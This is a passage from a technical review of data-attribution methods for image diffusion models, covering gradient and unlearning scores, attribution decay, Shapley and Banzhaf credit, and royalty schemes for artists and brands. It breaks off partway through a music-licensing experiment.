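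ELBO of the picture under the full model − ELBO under the unlearned model

For text-to-image models, the program instead trains the model to respond to a prompt describing the missing style as it previously responded to a prompt for the same content in another style. This is necessary because a model that wasn't trained on the style wouldn't have been trained on its prompts either.

Murata and colleagues tested how often GUDA identifies the same most influential group as actual retraining. On 2,048 generated CIFAR-10 images, with the ten classes as groups, it did so 72.7% of the time. Summing single-image scores from DAS, a gradient method, gave 71.6%, and CLIP similarity gave 66.2%. GUDA's lead over DAS is too small to mean much, but GUDA took 2 hours, while DAS took 35 and retraining took 208. On Stable Diffusion images in 16 artistic styles, GUDA matched retraining 45.6% of the time, compared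 with 33.8% for CLIP similarity and about 6% for guessing. GUDA took about 9 hours on these images, and retraining took 46.

These figures concern only the top of the ranking. Over all the groups, the rank correlation between GUDA and retraining was 0.27 for the CIFAR-10 classes and 0.24 for the styles. So GUDA is reasonable for finding the main influence on a picture but poor for dividing credit among all the groups. It needs only one unlearned model per group because it considers only one removal per group. Estimating a Shapley value this way would mean unlearning many combinations of groups.

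### Gradient estimates for single images

Gradient methods need no additional training. An image's gradient shows how each of the model's parameters would have to change to alter some output, such as the loss on that image. By comparing the gradients of a training image and a generated picture, a researcher can predict roughly how removing the first would affect the second. TRAK and D-TRAK calculate the credit of training image i for picture x as

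τᵢ = g(xᵢ)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ g(x)

g is a gradient compressed by random projection to a few thousand numbers, Φ contains the compressed gradients of all the training images, and λ keeps the calculation stable. The matrix in the middle reduces the weight of changes that many training images share. TRAK uses the gradient of the diffusion loss. D-TRAK uses the gradient of the squared size of the model's noise estimate, which has less theoretical justification but worked better in tests. DAS (Diffusion Attribution Score) targets the change in the noise estimates instead of the change in loss. K-FAC influence functions, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues used, avoid random projection by approximating the middle matrix separately for each layer.

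Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, compared several of these methods on single pictures. They used the removal test of Serrà and colleagues, which removes the top 2% of training images for every picture in a set before retraining once. The results below are AUCs, averaged over four measures of image similarity. A score of 0.5 means that the pictures changed no more than after random removal, and 1 means that the two kinds of removal were completely distinguishable:

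| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| D-TRAK | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| DAS | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Unlearning the generated picture | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| TID | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

The fourth method, mirrored unlearning by Serrà and colleagues, makes the model forget the generated picture and checks which training images it then handles differently. TID, the new method by Liu and colleagues, combines a target like DAS's with layer-by-layer curvature like K-FAC's, and compares all images under the same noise. All five methods do better than random removal, so they find images that matter. On MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, the older gradient methods barely beat CLIP similarity.

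TID's score is sensitive to small design choices. On CIFAR-10, using the gradient of the diffusion loss instead of the model's output lowered it from 0.84 to 0.76, and using different noise for each image had the same effect. Switching to the kind of curvature estimate used in K-FAC influence functions lowered it to 0.79, though Liu and colleagues didn't test the complete K-FAC method. They also trained a small network, TIDE, to imitate TID's rankings. It scored between 0.75 and 0.86 and can attribute a picture in milliseconds, faster than the generator can make it.

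These successes don't carry over to crediting contributors for global utilities. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, D-TRAK had an LDS of −8.8% and DAS −5.7% for the aesthetic score on ArtBench. Neither method uses the aesthetic score in its calculation, and DAS squares the change it estimates, so an artist who improves the pictures can get the same credit as one who makes them worse.

Even with a suitable target, gradient scores provide no basis for choosing between Shapley and Banzhaf values. To credit a contributor, researchers usually add up the scores of that contributor's images, which assumes that an image's effect doesn't depend on what else is in the training set. If that were true, a contributor's marginal contribution would be the same whichever other contributors were included, so its leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values would be equal.

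## Who gets credit when removing any one image changes nothing?

If a generator has enough training images, it may make almost the same picture whichever one a researcher removes. Leave-one-out then gives every image practically no credit. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, tested whether this happens as training sets grow. They removed one player at a time and regenerated the picture from the same prompt and random noise. A player was a single image, all the photographs of one person or all the works of one artist. The largest change that any of these removals causes is the picture's counterfactual radius:

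CR = maxᵢ distance(original picture, picture without player i)

A small radius means that the picture didn't depend on any single player.

### Removing an image without retraining

Measuring a radius by retraining requires training a new model for every player. Dai and Gifford avoid this with a diffusion ensemble, a group of separately trained diffusion models whose noise estimates are averaged at each step of generation. Each model trains on a different selection of players. To remove an artist, they switch off every model that trained on the artist's work and generate the picture with the others.

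For this to work, every player must belong to the same number of components, and no two players can belong to exactly the same ones. Four components are enough for six painters:

| Component | Trains on |
|---|---|
| 1 | Monet, Van Gogh, Picasso |
| 2 | Monet, Rembrandt, Cézanne |
| 3 | Van Gogh, Rembrandt, Degas |
| 4 | Picasso, Cézanne, Degas |

To remove Monet, the researcher switches off components 1 and 2. Components 3 and 4 were trained without any Monets, and together they cover the other five painters.

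The number of players this scheme can handle grows very quickly with the number of components. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, an earlier version of the study, Dai and Gifford (2024) usually trained 22 components, each on about half of the data. There are 705,432 ways to choose 11 of the 22, so 22 models can replace hundreds of thousands of retrained ones.

The remaining components don't change, so a removal adds no new training noise, but it does alter more than one player's influence. With Monet gone, Degas is in both remaining components, while the other four painters are in only one each. A large radius could therefore come partly from this reweighting. A small radius is harder to dismiss, because an ensemble with no exposure to the player still makes nearly the same picture.

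The ensembles also generate images reasonably well. Their FIDs rarely differed by much more than a factor of two from those of single models trained on the same data, although ensembles with little training data made blurry images.

### Attribution decay

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on 256 to 162,770 images from seven public datasets and measured the radius of 25 to 100 pictures from each. The average radius shrank as the training set grew, roughly following a power law, which they call attribution decay. The fit had an R² of 0.85 for pixel distance and 0.59 for a semantic distance based on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Differences between the datasets probably explain some of the remaining variation.

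The radius is a maximum over all players, so a training set with more players has more chances to produce a large change. The decline is more convincing because it occurred despite those extra chances.

They also compared small and large training sets under various conditions:

| Comparison | Training images | p-value for the decline |
|---|---|---|
| Players are single images | smallest and largest sets | below 10⁻⁴ |
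| Players are people | smallest and largest sets | below 10⁻⁵³ |
| Players are artists | 1,336 and 50,000 | below 10⁻²² |
| Separately retrained models | 256 and 1,024 | below 10⁻⁴ |
| Generation from text prompts | 712 and 162,770 | below 10⁻²¹ |
| Generation from class labels | 256 and 8,192 | below 10⁻¹³ |
| Same proportion removed each time | 256 and 8,192 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Same number of epochs | 10,627 and 162,770 | below 10⁻¹² (pixel), below 0.002 (semantic) |

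The retraining comparison is the best evidence that ensembles don't cause the decay. Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on two sets of handwritten digits, one with 256 images and one with 1,024. They trained one model on each full set and one for every possible removal of a single image. The radius was still smaller for the larger set. But both sets are tiny, so the evidence for decay at larger sizes comes from ensembles alone.

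Removing one image might also matter less in a larger dataset because the image is a smaller share of it. The fixed-proportion test checks this explanation by removing the same share of each dataset. The researchers divided the digits into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, about 3 images out of 256 or 85 out of 8,192. Removing the 85 still changed the generated pictures less than removing the 3, apparently because the other digits in the larger set supplied most of what the missing ones would have.

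The evidence for artists is weaker than it looks from the p-value. It comes from comparing only two ensembles, one trained on faces from artworks and the other on ArtBench, so the subject matter changed along with the number of images. In the 2024 version, both also used Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, a network that compresses images for the diffusion model. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that this autoencoder may have been trained on some of the same images, and switching off components wouldn't remove that influence. For faces, they avoided the problem by repeating the experiment with their own autoencoder.

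A small radius is still not zero, so they looked for pictures that no removal changed at all by training an ensemble on digits with only black and white pixels. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 (about 0.4%) had a radius of exactly zero. The players were 190 random blocks of about 316 digits each, so removing any one block left these 14 pictures unchanged. However, each component trained on only about a tenth of the data, so a removal switched off about 2 of the 20 components instead of the usual half, which makes an unchanged picture more likely.

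Commercial generators train on far more images than any of these ensembles did. The 2024 version extrapolates the trend to 100 million images and predicts an imperceptible radius. The prediction is plausible, but 100 million is about 600 times the size of the largest training set in the study.

### How often is the closest match wrong?

Dai and Gifford used the same ensembles to test attribution by similarity. They found the training image closest to a generated picture, removed the player that image belonged to, and regenerated the picture. If the new picture was still closest to the removed image, they counted the attribution as false, because the model could evidently produce the resemblance without that player.

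Any removal can change the closest match by chance, so they also removed random players. If p₁ is the probability that the match stays the same after removing the matched player, and p₂ is the probability that it stays the same after removing a random one, then

false attribution rate = p₁ / p₂

For example, if the match survives 60% of the targeted removals and 80% of the random ones, the false attribution rate is 75%.

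The rate rose with the size of the training set, almost without interruption in two series of 62 ensembles, one trained on handwritten digits and the other on pictures of clothing. For example, in an art ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks, the closest match to one generated picture was *Man in Prayer*, a painting by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and removing Campin's works changed the picture substantially. With 50,000 artworks, the closest match to another picture was a landscape by Thomas Jones, and removing all of Jones's works barely changed it.

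"False" here means only that the matched player wasn't necessary. If the match is one of two near-identical lighthouse photographs, the attribution counts as false, even though both photographs would still receive Shapley and Banzhaf credit.

### Ten images that can each do the job

Suppose a model can make a certain lighthouse picture if its training data includes at least one of n photographs. The utility of a training set is 1 if it includes any of these photographs and 0 otherwise.

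Suppose any one of n photographs in the training set is enough to produce the full score of 1. Leave-one-out gives each photograph zero because the others are still there. For the Shapley value, the photographs are added in random order. The first one adds 1 and the others add nothing, and each is equally likely to be first, so each gets 1/n. For the Banzhaf value, a fair coin toss decides whether each of the other photographs is included. A photograph adds 1 only if all n − 1 others are left out, so each gets 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

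| Photographs | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each | Banzhaf, each | Banzhaf, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸ |

Adding a million irrelevant images to the training set wouldn't change any of these numbers. Removing all the photographs would lower the utility from 1 to 0, and if they formed a single player, all three methods would give that player a credit of 1. So a tiny counterfactual radius doesn't imply that the training images as a group deserve no credit.

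Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, get the same result for classifiers trained on several groups of interchangeable examples. Leave-one-out gives every example zero, and the Shapley value divides each group's worth equally among its members. They warn against using either to decide which data to keep. In one test with ten groups, the ten examples with the highest Shapley values covered only 6.0 groups on average, while a method that accounted for the examples it had already chosen covered 9.7. Leave-one-out can be even more misleading, because a developer who deleted every photograph with zero credit would delete all ten and have none left of the lighthouse.

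Duplicates can also reverse a ranking. In the earlier storm picture, a lighthouse photograph alone is worth 6, a sea photograph alone is worth 1, and the two together are worth 9. Adding more copies of the lighthouse photograph gives:

| Lighthouse copies | All lighthouses, Shapley | Sea, Shapley | All lighthouses, Banzhaf | Sea, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 6.67 | 2.33 | 7 | 2.5 |
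| 3 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 5.25 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 6.18 | 2.82 | 0.14 | 3.00 |

With ten copies, the sea photograph gets about 22 times as much Banzhaf credit as all the lighthouses combined, although the generated picture mainly shows a lighthouse. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves the general pattern for games with diminishing returns. As a player makes more copies of its data, the copies' total Shapley credit approaches what the player would be worth alone, while their total Banzhaf and leave-one-out credits approach zero.

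The Banzhaf result comes from a study of players who copy their own data to get more credit. It is an advantage there, but a disadvantage when many artists independently make similar work. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) points out that the Shapley value gives half the credit to someone who duplicates an entire dataset without adding anything.

### When one image isn't enough

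A real generator probably can't learn to draw a lighthouse from one photograph without copying it. Suppose instead that it needs at least k of ten interchangeable photographs:

| Photographs needed | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each | Banzhaf, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

Each of the ten photographs has a Shapley value of 0.1 however many are needed to produce the image, because they are interchangeable and their credits must add up to 1. The Banzhaf value is high only when about half of the photographs are just enough. If half are more than enough or far too few, adding one more rarely matters.

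For large training sets, half the data often seems to be more than enough, as the likelihood results of Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggested. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) reports that two models trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces turned the same noise into nearly identical pictures, with a few exceptions. A single training image's Banzhaf value for one generated picture should then be close to zero.

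Any larger Shapley credit must come mostly from small subsets, where the model may copy its training images. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) found such copying in models trained on 300 and 3,000 faces. In the ten-photograph example where one photograph is enough, all of the Shapley credit comes from adding a photograph to an empty training set. This is a reasonable way to divide credit for the picture's existence, but it is little help in predicting how the finished generator would change if a photograph were removed.

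### Can anyone measure such small shares?

Suppose a researcher trains one model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten photographs, and any one photograph is enough. Suppose also that the standard deviation of the utility between training runs is 0.1, or 10% of its range. The calculation includes every subset, so the only error comes from training:

| Method | True credit, each | Standard error |
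|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.1 | 0.022 |
| Banzhaf | 0.002 | 0.006 |

The Shapley credit is more than four times its standard error, so the researcher could tell these photographs from irrelevant ones. The Banzhaf credit is a third of its standard error. Reducing that error to half the credit would take about 41 training runs per subset, or 42,000 models in total.

The Banzhaf value has the smaller error here, as Wang and Jia's work on noisy utilities suggests. But their guarantee applies to players who differ by some minimum amount at every subset size. A useful photograph and an irrelevant one differ only when no other useful photograph is present, so almost all subsets add noise but no information about the difference.

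Shapley shares also become impractical to measure as the group grows. With 1,000 interchangeable photographs, each would get 0.001. At the same noise level, distinguishing that share from zero would take roughly 160,000 models, even with an efficient estimator. The researcher could use symmetry to divide the group's credit by 1,000, but would need to know in advance which photographs are interchangeable.

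Measuring the group as a single player is far easier. Its credit of 1 is ten times the noise in one training run, so comparing a few models trained with and without the group would be enough. Friedrich and colleagues removed unsafe images and showed that a real group's effect can also be measured, although removing just one of those images would presumably have had no detectable effect.

### Why the ensembles can't supply Shapley values

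A diffusion ensemble can produce thousands of altered models without retraining, but almost all of them are missing exactly one player. Computing the Shapley value requires subsets of every size, so these models are not enough.

In the six-painter ensemble, removing two painters can remove others as well. Removing Monet and Van Gogh switches off components 1, 2 and 3. Only component 4 remains, and it was trained on Picasso, Cézanne and Degas, so Rembrandt is lost too. Removing Monet and Degas switches off all four components. The components can be combined to cover only 11 of the 63 non-empty subsets of painters: four with three painters, six with five, and the full set.

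The same happens with 22 components that each train on half the data. On average, removing one player leaves 11 components, removing two leaves about 5.5, and removing five leaves less than one. Removing half of several thousand artists is not feasible. Dai and Gifford list the lack of combined removals as a limitation of their analysis.

Each component is a diffusion model trained on roughly half of the players, so a researcher could use the 22 components as a small sample for estimating Banzhaf values. But the ArtBench ensemble had 2,108 artists, so even with a purely additive utility and no training noise, sample reuse would leave a total squared error nearly 100 times the sum of the squared credits.

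Training one component on each artist would let the researcher build a model for any subset of artists by averaging their components. However, no component would learn from two artists together, and many would probably copy the few paintings they were trained on. The averaged model could behave very differently from a single model trained on all the artists in the subset, which is the model that defines the utility.

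### Redundancy and memorised images

Dai and Gifford conjecture that attribution decays because the features a model needs are spread redundantly through its training data. If so, removing duplicates could make images easier to attribute, and other kinds of generative model might show the same decay. They didn't test either prediction.

The two models trained on separate sets of faces somewhat support the conjecture. They also suggest that removing duplicates would have limited effect, because the researchers had already removed images with a similarity above 0.95 between the two sets. Different faces apparently contain much of the same information about how to draw a face.

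Some of the agreement may come from the random noise instead. According to *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026), models trained on only 500 images each made very similar pictures when the sampling program gave them the same noise at every step. With different noise, the similarity disappeared. Dai and Gifford reuse the same noise after every removal, which keeps the radius small for reasons unrelated to the data. Reusing the noise can't explain why the radius falls as the training set grows, since they do it at every size.

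Removing one training image generally changes a generator's output less as the training set grows, but memorised images are an exception. Dai and Gifford note that generators trained on about a billion images still produce near-copies of training images, at a rate of around one in a million. An output can also be a copy even when removing any one image barely changes it. If the training set contains 50 files of the same painting, the model may reproduce the painting almost exactly, and removing any one file will change nothing.

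The licensing specialist Paul Melcher makes a similar objection in Kaptur's *can ai images be traced back to their sources*, that removing one file doesn't remove the work, which survives in reproductions, crops and descriptions. Removing everything listed under the artist's name doesn't necessarily remove it either, because other people may have posted copies.

### What the result means for copyright

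Some press coverage went further than the evidence. Gizmodo wrote in *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* (2026) that it is impossible to establish a causal link between a particular work and a generated image, even when the two look exactly alike. Dai and Gifford qualify their claim with "often" in their title and explicitly allow for memorised images.

They also emphasise that they study leave-one-out attribution and that their results don't rule out attribution to groups. They think other attribution methods seem to work because researchers usually test them by removing many influential images at once. However, they add that refining such methods probably won't make it possible to attribute pictures to individual images, people or artists. That is reasonable if attribution means finding one player whose absence would change the picture. Under the Shapley value, an artist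 can receive a share without being necessary, so the experiments don't show whether such a share is justified.

Dai accepts that the training images matter as a group. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, quotes him as saying that with none of the artwork, the model wouldn't exist. Dai also sees an irony in treating training as infringement: "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is."

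Access to the original work is a key element in establishing copyright infringement. Dai and Gifford suggest that unattributability appears to refute access, because a model trained without the work would have generated much the same image. But the developer did train its actual model on the work, and Yavuz notes that a company could still be liable for the training itself. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, is more cautious in MIT's article, saying that reliable attribution would help distinguish copying from coincidence, but that courts will need other ways to assess copying if attribution fails for the models that matter.

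Gifford argues that companies should use the method to show that their outputs aren't derived from individual people or works. A company could generate pictures until it found one with a small enough radius. Melcher objects that this presents untraceability as a form of compliance. The test is also a poor safeguard against copying, because a near-copy of a widely duplicated painting could pass.

A legal test based on what a model can reproduce would avoid that problem. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect courts to find that a language model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. If courts treated image generators the same way, a model could count as containing a copy of an easily extracted painting even if removing any single training file left the output unchanged.

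## What changes when credit goes to artists and is paid in money?

Artists, brands and photo agencies own collections of images, so most payment proposals treat each collection as a single player. This also greatly reduces the number of possible subsets. In the logo experiment by Lee and colleagues, four brands supplied 30 images each, which gives 16 subsets of brands instead of about 10³⁶ subsets of images. A whole collection's effect is also easier to distinguish from training noise than a single image's.

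A collection's value is generally not the sum of its images' values. Suppose four interchangeable images help a model reproduce a picture, and only the number of images matters:

| Images in the training set | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9.5 |

Artists A and B own two images each. Removing either of A's images from the full set lowers the utility by 0.5, so A's leave-one-out credits add up to 1. But removing both lowers it by 1.5. Lu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that sums of single-image estimates often understate a group's influence. They can also overstate it. If the picture needed all four images, removing any one of them would lower the utility by the full 9.5, and A's credits would add up to 19, even though removing both of A's images would also lower it by only 9.5.

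Shapley credits always add up to the same total, but grouping photographs by artist can change each artist's share. In the earlier case where any one of ten photographs is enough for a utility of 1, suppose artist A owns nine of them and artist B owns one. If the artists are the players, each gets 0.5, because either collection is enough. If the photographs are the players, each photograph gets 0.1, so A gets 0.9 and B gets 0.1. Neither division is obviously fairer, because the first doesn't reflect how much each artist supplied and the second pays A for redundant photographs.

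### The Shapley royalty share

Wang and colleagues set out the fullest scheme for paying royalties on single generated images. When a customer generates a picture x, the utility of a subset of copyright owners is

v(S) = log p_S(x | prompt) − log p_∅(x | prompt)

Here p_S is the probability density under a model trained on data from the owners in S, and p_∅ is the density under a base model trained on none of their data. With logarithms to base 2, an owner whose data doubles the density adds one bit, whatever the starting level. Subtracting the base model's log density sets the utility of the empty subset to zero and leaves the Shapley values unchanged.

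The scheme then converts each owner's Shapley value into a share of the money:

royalty share of owner i = φᵢ / Σⱼ φⱼ

Negative values count as zero in both places. If Monet, Van Gogh, Picasso and Rembrandt had Shapley values of 6, 3, 1 and −2, they would receive 60, 30, 10 and 0 cents of each dollar set aside for royalties. If negative values were kept, Monet would receive 75 cents and Rembrandt would owe 25.

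A busy service couldn't calculate each owner's share for every picture, so Wang and colleagues suggest doing it for a random sample and applying the average shares to the day's income. This gives the right totals on average as long as the price of a picture is unrelated to who contributed to it. They expect the scheme to work best with a few owners, because the royalties for very small collections would be tiny and noisy.

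### The painting and logo experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the scheme on two sets of images. The four painters' works came from WikiArt, which contains about 80,000 artworks. The second set came from FlickrLogo-27, which contains photographs of 27 brands' logos, and the players were Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google. In both tests, they trained the base model on the other artists or brands in the collection.

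They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with LoRA for 10 epochs, using captions such as "A painting in the style of" followed by the artist's name. They don't state how many models they trained, but computing exact Shapley values for four owners requires 16 models per dataset, including the base model. They averaged the royalty shares over 20 target pictures for each artist or brand.

The largest shares had gone to the painters with the closest style, and the same pattern held for the logos, and for original works as well as generated ones. When the prompt asked for a combination of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, the shares reflected the mixture. In a further test with CIFAR-100 photographs of aquarium fish as targets, the largest share went to aquarium fish, followed by other fish, aquatic mammals and furniture, as expected.

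These results show that the scheme can find the obvious main contributor, but they are weaker evidence that the amounts are right. This is partly because of how Wang and colleagues estimate the likelihood. For each model, they generate 20 pictures from random noise and stop just before the last denoising step. They then calculate the probability density of that step turning each unfinished picture into the target, and average the 20 densities. The last step adds very little noise, so nearly all of the average comes from the picture closest to the target, and the utility mostly measures how close that picture came. A model trained on Monet should come closer to a Monet, but an accurate likelihood would take far more than 20 pictures.

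The scheme also pays owners whose work has little to do with the picture. When the prompt asked for a Coca-Cola or DHL logo, the four brands received nearly equal shares. Wang and colleagues consider this a sensible result that favours no one. The brands may even deserve the money, if the model learns something about logos in general from any set of logo photographs. But the shares don't show how much each owner contributed, because the scheme divides each contribution by the total. Each brand would get about a quarter of the money whether it had raised the log-likelihood by 10 or by 0.01. Coca-Cola would get nothing for a picture of its own logo, because it wasn't a player.

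### How much should the developer keep?

The royalty shares divide whatever money the developer sets aside for copyright owners. Wang and colleagues suggest calculating that amount too, by adding the developer as a player. Any subset without the developer has a utility of zero, because nobody else can train the model.

The developer's share then depends on how replaceable the owners are. With four owners and a total utility of 1, the Shapley values would be:

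| How the owners' data combine | Developer | Each owner |
|---|---|---|
| Any one owner's data is enough | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Each owner adds the same amount | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| The model needs all four | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In tests on a painting in Van Gogh's style and a Sprite logo, the developer received a much larger share than any data owner. This split may reasonably describe bargaining power, but it's a poor deal for artists whose work has many close substitutes. It also treats the developer as irreplaceable, although another company might have been able to train a similar model.

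### Splitting one collection among several names

A contributor can sometimes earn more by pretending to be several contributors. In the four-image example, A and B each have a Shapley value of 4.75. Suppose B now registers the two images under separate names. A's collection adds 8 if it comes first, 3 if it comes second and 1.5 if it comes last, which averages 4.17:

| | A | B in total |
|---|---|---|
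| B registers once | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| B registers twice | 4.17 | 5.33 |

Using two names instead of one moves 0.58 from A to B, even though the images and the model haven't changed. B gains because the images added first are worth the most, and one of B's names now comes first in two-thirds of the random orders instead of half.

Lee and colleagues call this a shell company attack. They prove that it pays on average when the images are random draws from one source and the expected utility u(s) of s images satisfies

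u(s + 3) − 3u(s + 2) + 3u(s + 1) − u(s) > 0

In the example, successive images add 6, 2, 1 and 0.5. These gains shrink quickly at first and then more slowly, so the condition holds. It doesn't hold for every generator. If a model needed a few images before it improved much, and the four images added 1, 2, 2 and 1, splitting would lower B's total from 3 to 2.67.

### The faithful group Shapley value

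To prevent this, Lee and colleagues propose five axioms for valuing groups. Linearity and efficiency work as before, and the other three are:

- **Null player:** a group gets zero if no selection of its images ever changes the utility.
- **Symmetry:** two groups of the same size get equal credit if their images can be paired off so that swapping them never changes the utility.
- **Faithfulness:** a group's credit doesn't depend on how the other contributors divide up their data.

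Adding up the Shapley values of a group's individual images is the only rule that satisfies all five axioms. If every image is its own group, the axioms reduce to Shapley's, so each image gets its ordinary Shapley value. By faithfulness, each image outside A's group keeps that value when A's images are grouped. By efficiency, A gets the rest of the total, which is the sum of its own images' Shapley values. In the four-image example, A gets 4.75 however many names B uses.

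The drawback is that the individual images are players again. Lee and colleagues avoid estimating each one separately by rewriting the value of a group with s₀ of the n images as

(s₀/n) × [v(N) − v(∅)] + Σₛ T(s)

The first term pays the group in proportion to its number of images. The second corrects for whether its images are more or less useful than the others. At each subset size s, the algorithm draws subsets in which the group has roughly its normal share of the images. It adds one of the group's images to each subset, then tries an outside image instead, and records the difference in utility. For large subsets,

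T(s) ≈ n/(n − 1) × (s₀/n) × (1 − s₀/n) × average difference

This approximation is less accurate for small subsets, so the algorithm estimates those terms directly from the original formula.

Lee and colleagues prove that, for a group that makes up a fixed fraction of the data, the number of utility evaluations needed to estimate the group's value grows roughly in proportion to n, the number of images, ignoring logarithmic factors. Estimating every image's value and adding the results would take roughly n² evaluations. In synthetic games with 64, 128 and 256 players and a budget of 20,000 evaluations, their method had lower average errors than seven existing estimators.

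The algorithm still requires a lot of training for an image generator. Applied directly to the 5,000 ArtBench paintings, it would need nearly 10,000 models for each artist, even with only one comparison at each subset size. The studies that treat the 258 artists as players estimated all 258 values from at most 1,000 subsets.

Lee and colleagues repeated the logo experiment to test the defence. They first treated each brand's 30 images as one group, then split Google's images into groups of 20 and 10, and did the same with Sprite's. Under the original royalty scheme, the split substantially increased both brands' total shares, and each received more than Vodafone for logos generated from a Vodafone prompt. With the faithful value, the shares hardly changed.

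The first result shows that splitting can matter for a real generator. The second mainly tests the estimator, because the exact faithful value can't change when a brand relabels its images. The estimates are also rough. A single sample took nearly 30 hours to compute, so Lee and colleagues used only two, and their results come from one experiment.

### Copied data and manipulated scores

A defense against splitting a collection across several names can make copying more profitable. Suppose A and B each own one lighthouse photograph, and either photograph alone gives a utility of 1. If B adds eight copies of their photograph to their collection, the ordinary group Shapley value still gives each artist 0.5. Under the faithful value, each of the ten images earns 0.1, so A gets 0.1 and B gets 0.9. B could also get 0.9 under the ordinary rule by registering each of their nine images under a different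 name.

Banzhaf values offer some protection against the kind of copying studied in *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020), because redundant copies eventually lower their owner's total credit, as in the earlier storm picture. But this protection disappears if a company divides a fixed sum in proportion to the credits. A's photograph and each of B's two copies have the same Banzhaf value, so B would receive two-thirds of the money.

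The Banzhaf value also doesn't stop someone from earning credit by contributing only stolen work, because symmetry gives the copy as much credit as the original. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates before calculating the values, but they consider it an open problem to prevent both copying and splitting for every kind of utility. Removing duplicates requires the platform to find altered copies and decide who owns the original.

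Contributors may also be able to manipulate the scores without copying anyone. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied a scheme that pays a fixed sum for the highest-ranked training examples. In tests on image classifiers and text generators, slightly altering a provider's data raised its payment to between 185% and 643% of the original amount.

In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested Shapley credits for ten participants who jointly trained image classifiers. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the lowest-ranked participant used manipulation to raise its share of the credit from 5% to 17% and moved up to second, while accuracy rose from 76.8% to 77.6%. The 5% is odd, because the normalisation they describe should give the lowest-ranked participant zero. But manipulation raised the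 participant's share in all nine combinations of dataset and model. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy rose from 70% to 77%, so the participant may have earned some of the additional credit.

Neither study tested image generators, but their results are a good reason not to assume that a high-scoring contributor supplied valuable original work.

### What the payments would reward

The choice of utility largely determines who gets paid. Global utilities like the ones Lin and colleagues used could penalise artists with unpopular styles. Suppose a model's average aesthetic score is 5 before it trains on either of two artists' work, 7 after training on only the first artist's, 4 after only the second's and 5.5 after both. The second artist's Shapley value is −1.25, even if some customers want that style and nobody else could have supplied it.

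A diversity score might favour the same artist, and so might the likelihood of pictures that customers requested in that style. I know of no direct measurement of how minority styles fare under these utilities, so this objection is plausible but unproven.

The developer also controls most of the calculation. It chooses the utility, the base model, the training procedure and the estimator, and outsiders usually can't repeat the calculation without the training data. In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend oversight by an auditor, a regulator or a collection society, which collects royalties for artists. *AME* proposes random checks backed by financial penalties, because a cryptographic proof that a deep learning calculation was done correctly typically takes several times as long as the calculation.

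*AME* splits credit for an image among the training data, the base model, the fine-tuning and the prompt, using similarity to the final image as the utility. Even unrelated images are somewhat similar, so weak contributors would get undeserved credit. To prevent this, *AME* divides a player's marginal contributions to small subsets by 101 if the player alone scores below 0.5.

This would also penalise players who are useful mainly in combination. In the earlier storm picture, the sea photograph scores only 1 out of 9 by itself but adds 3 once the model has a lighthouse. With *AME*'s penalty, its share of the credit would fall from 26% to less than 1%.

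### Payment in practice

Existing payments seem to depend little on measured influence. According to Zhang and colleagues, music licences for AI training, where they exist, pay flat fees negotiated for whole catalogues or genres. *AME* describes the allocation rules of licensing platforms such as Bria.ai as opaque, and says AI creator platforms generally don't disclose their profit-sharing algorithms. Artists on such platforms can't check whether a payment is based on retraining, visual similarity or the number of files they supplied.

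Researchers have proposed tying payment more directly to influence. *Computational Copyright* (2023) describes Generative Content ID, a system that would distribute royalties on generated music according to attribution. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) presents faster attribution as a step towards compensation, but its method keeps only the ranking of the training images, which can show who should be paid more but not how much more.

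Zhang and colleagues tested whether current scores are accurate enough to set royalties. They fine-tuned a music generator on 22 artists' catalogues, then retrained it without each catalogue in turn and measured the change in loss on 200 generated pieces. They compared these changes with scores from two gradient methods, D-TRAK and EKFAC.

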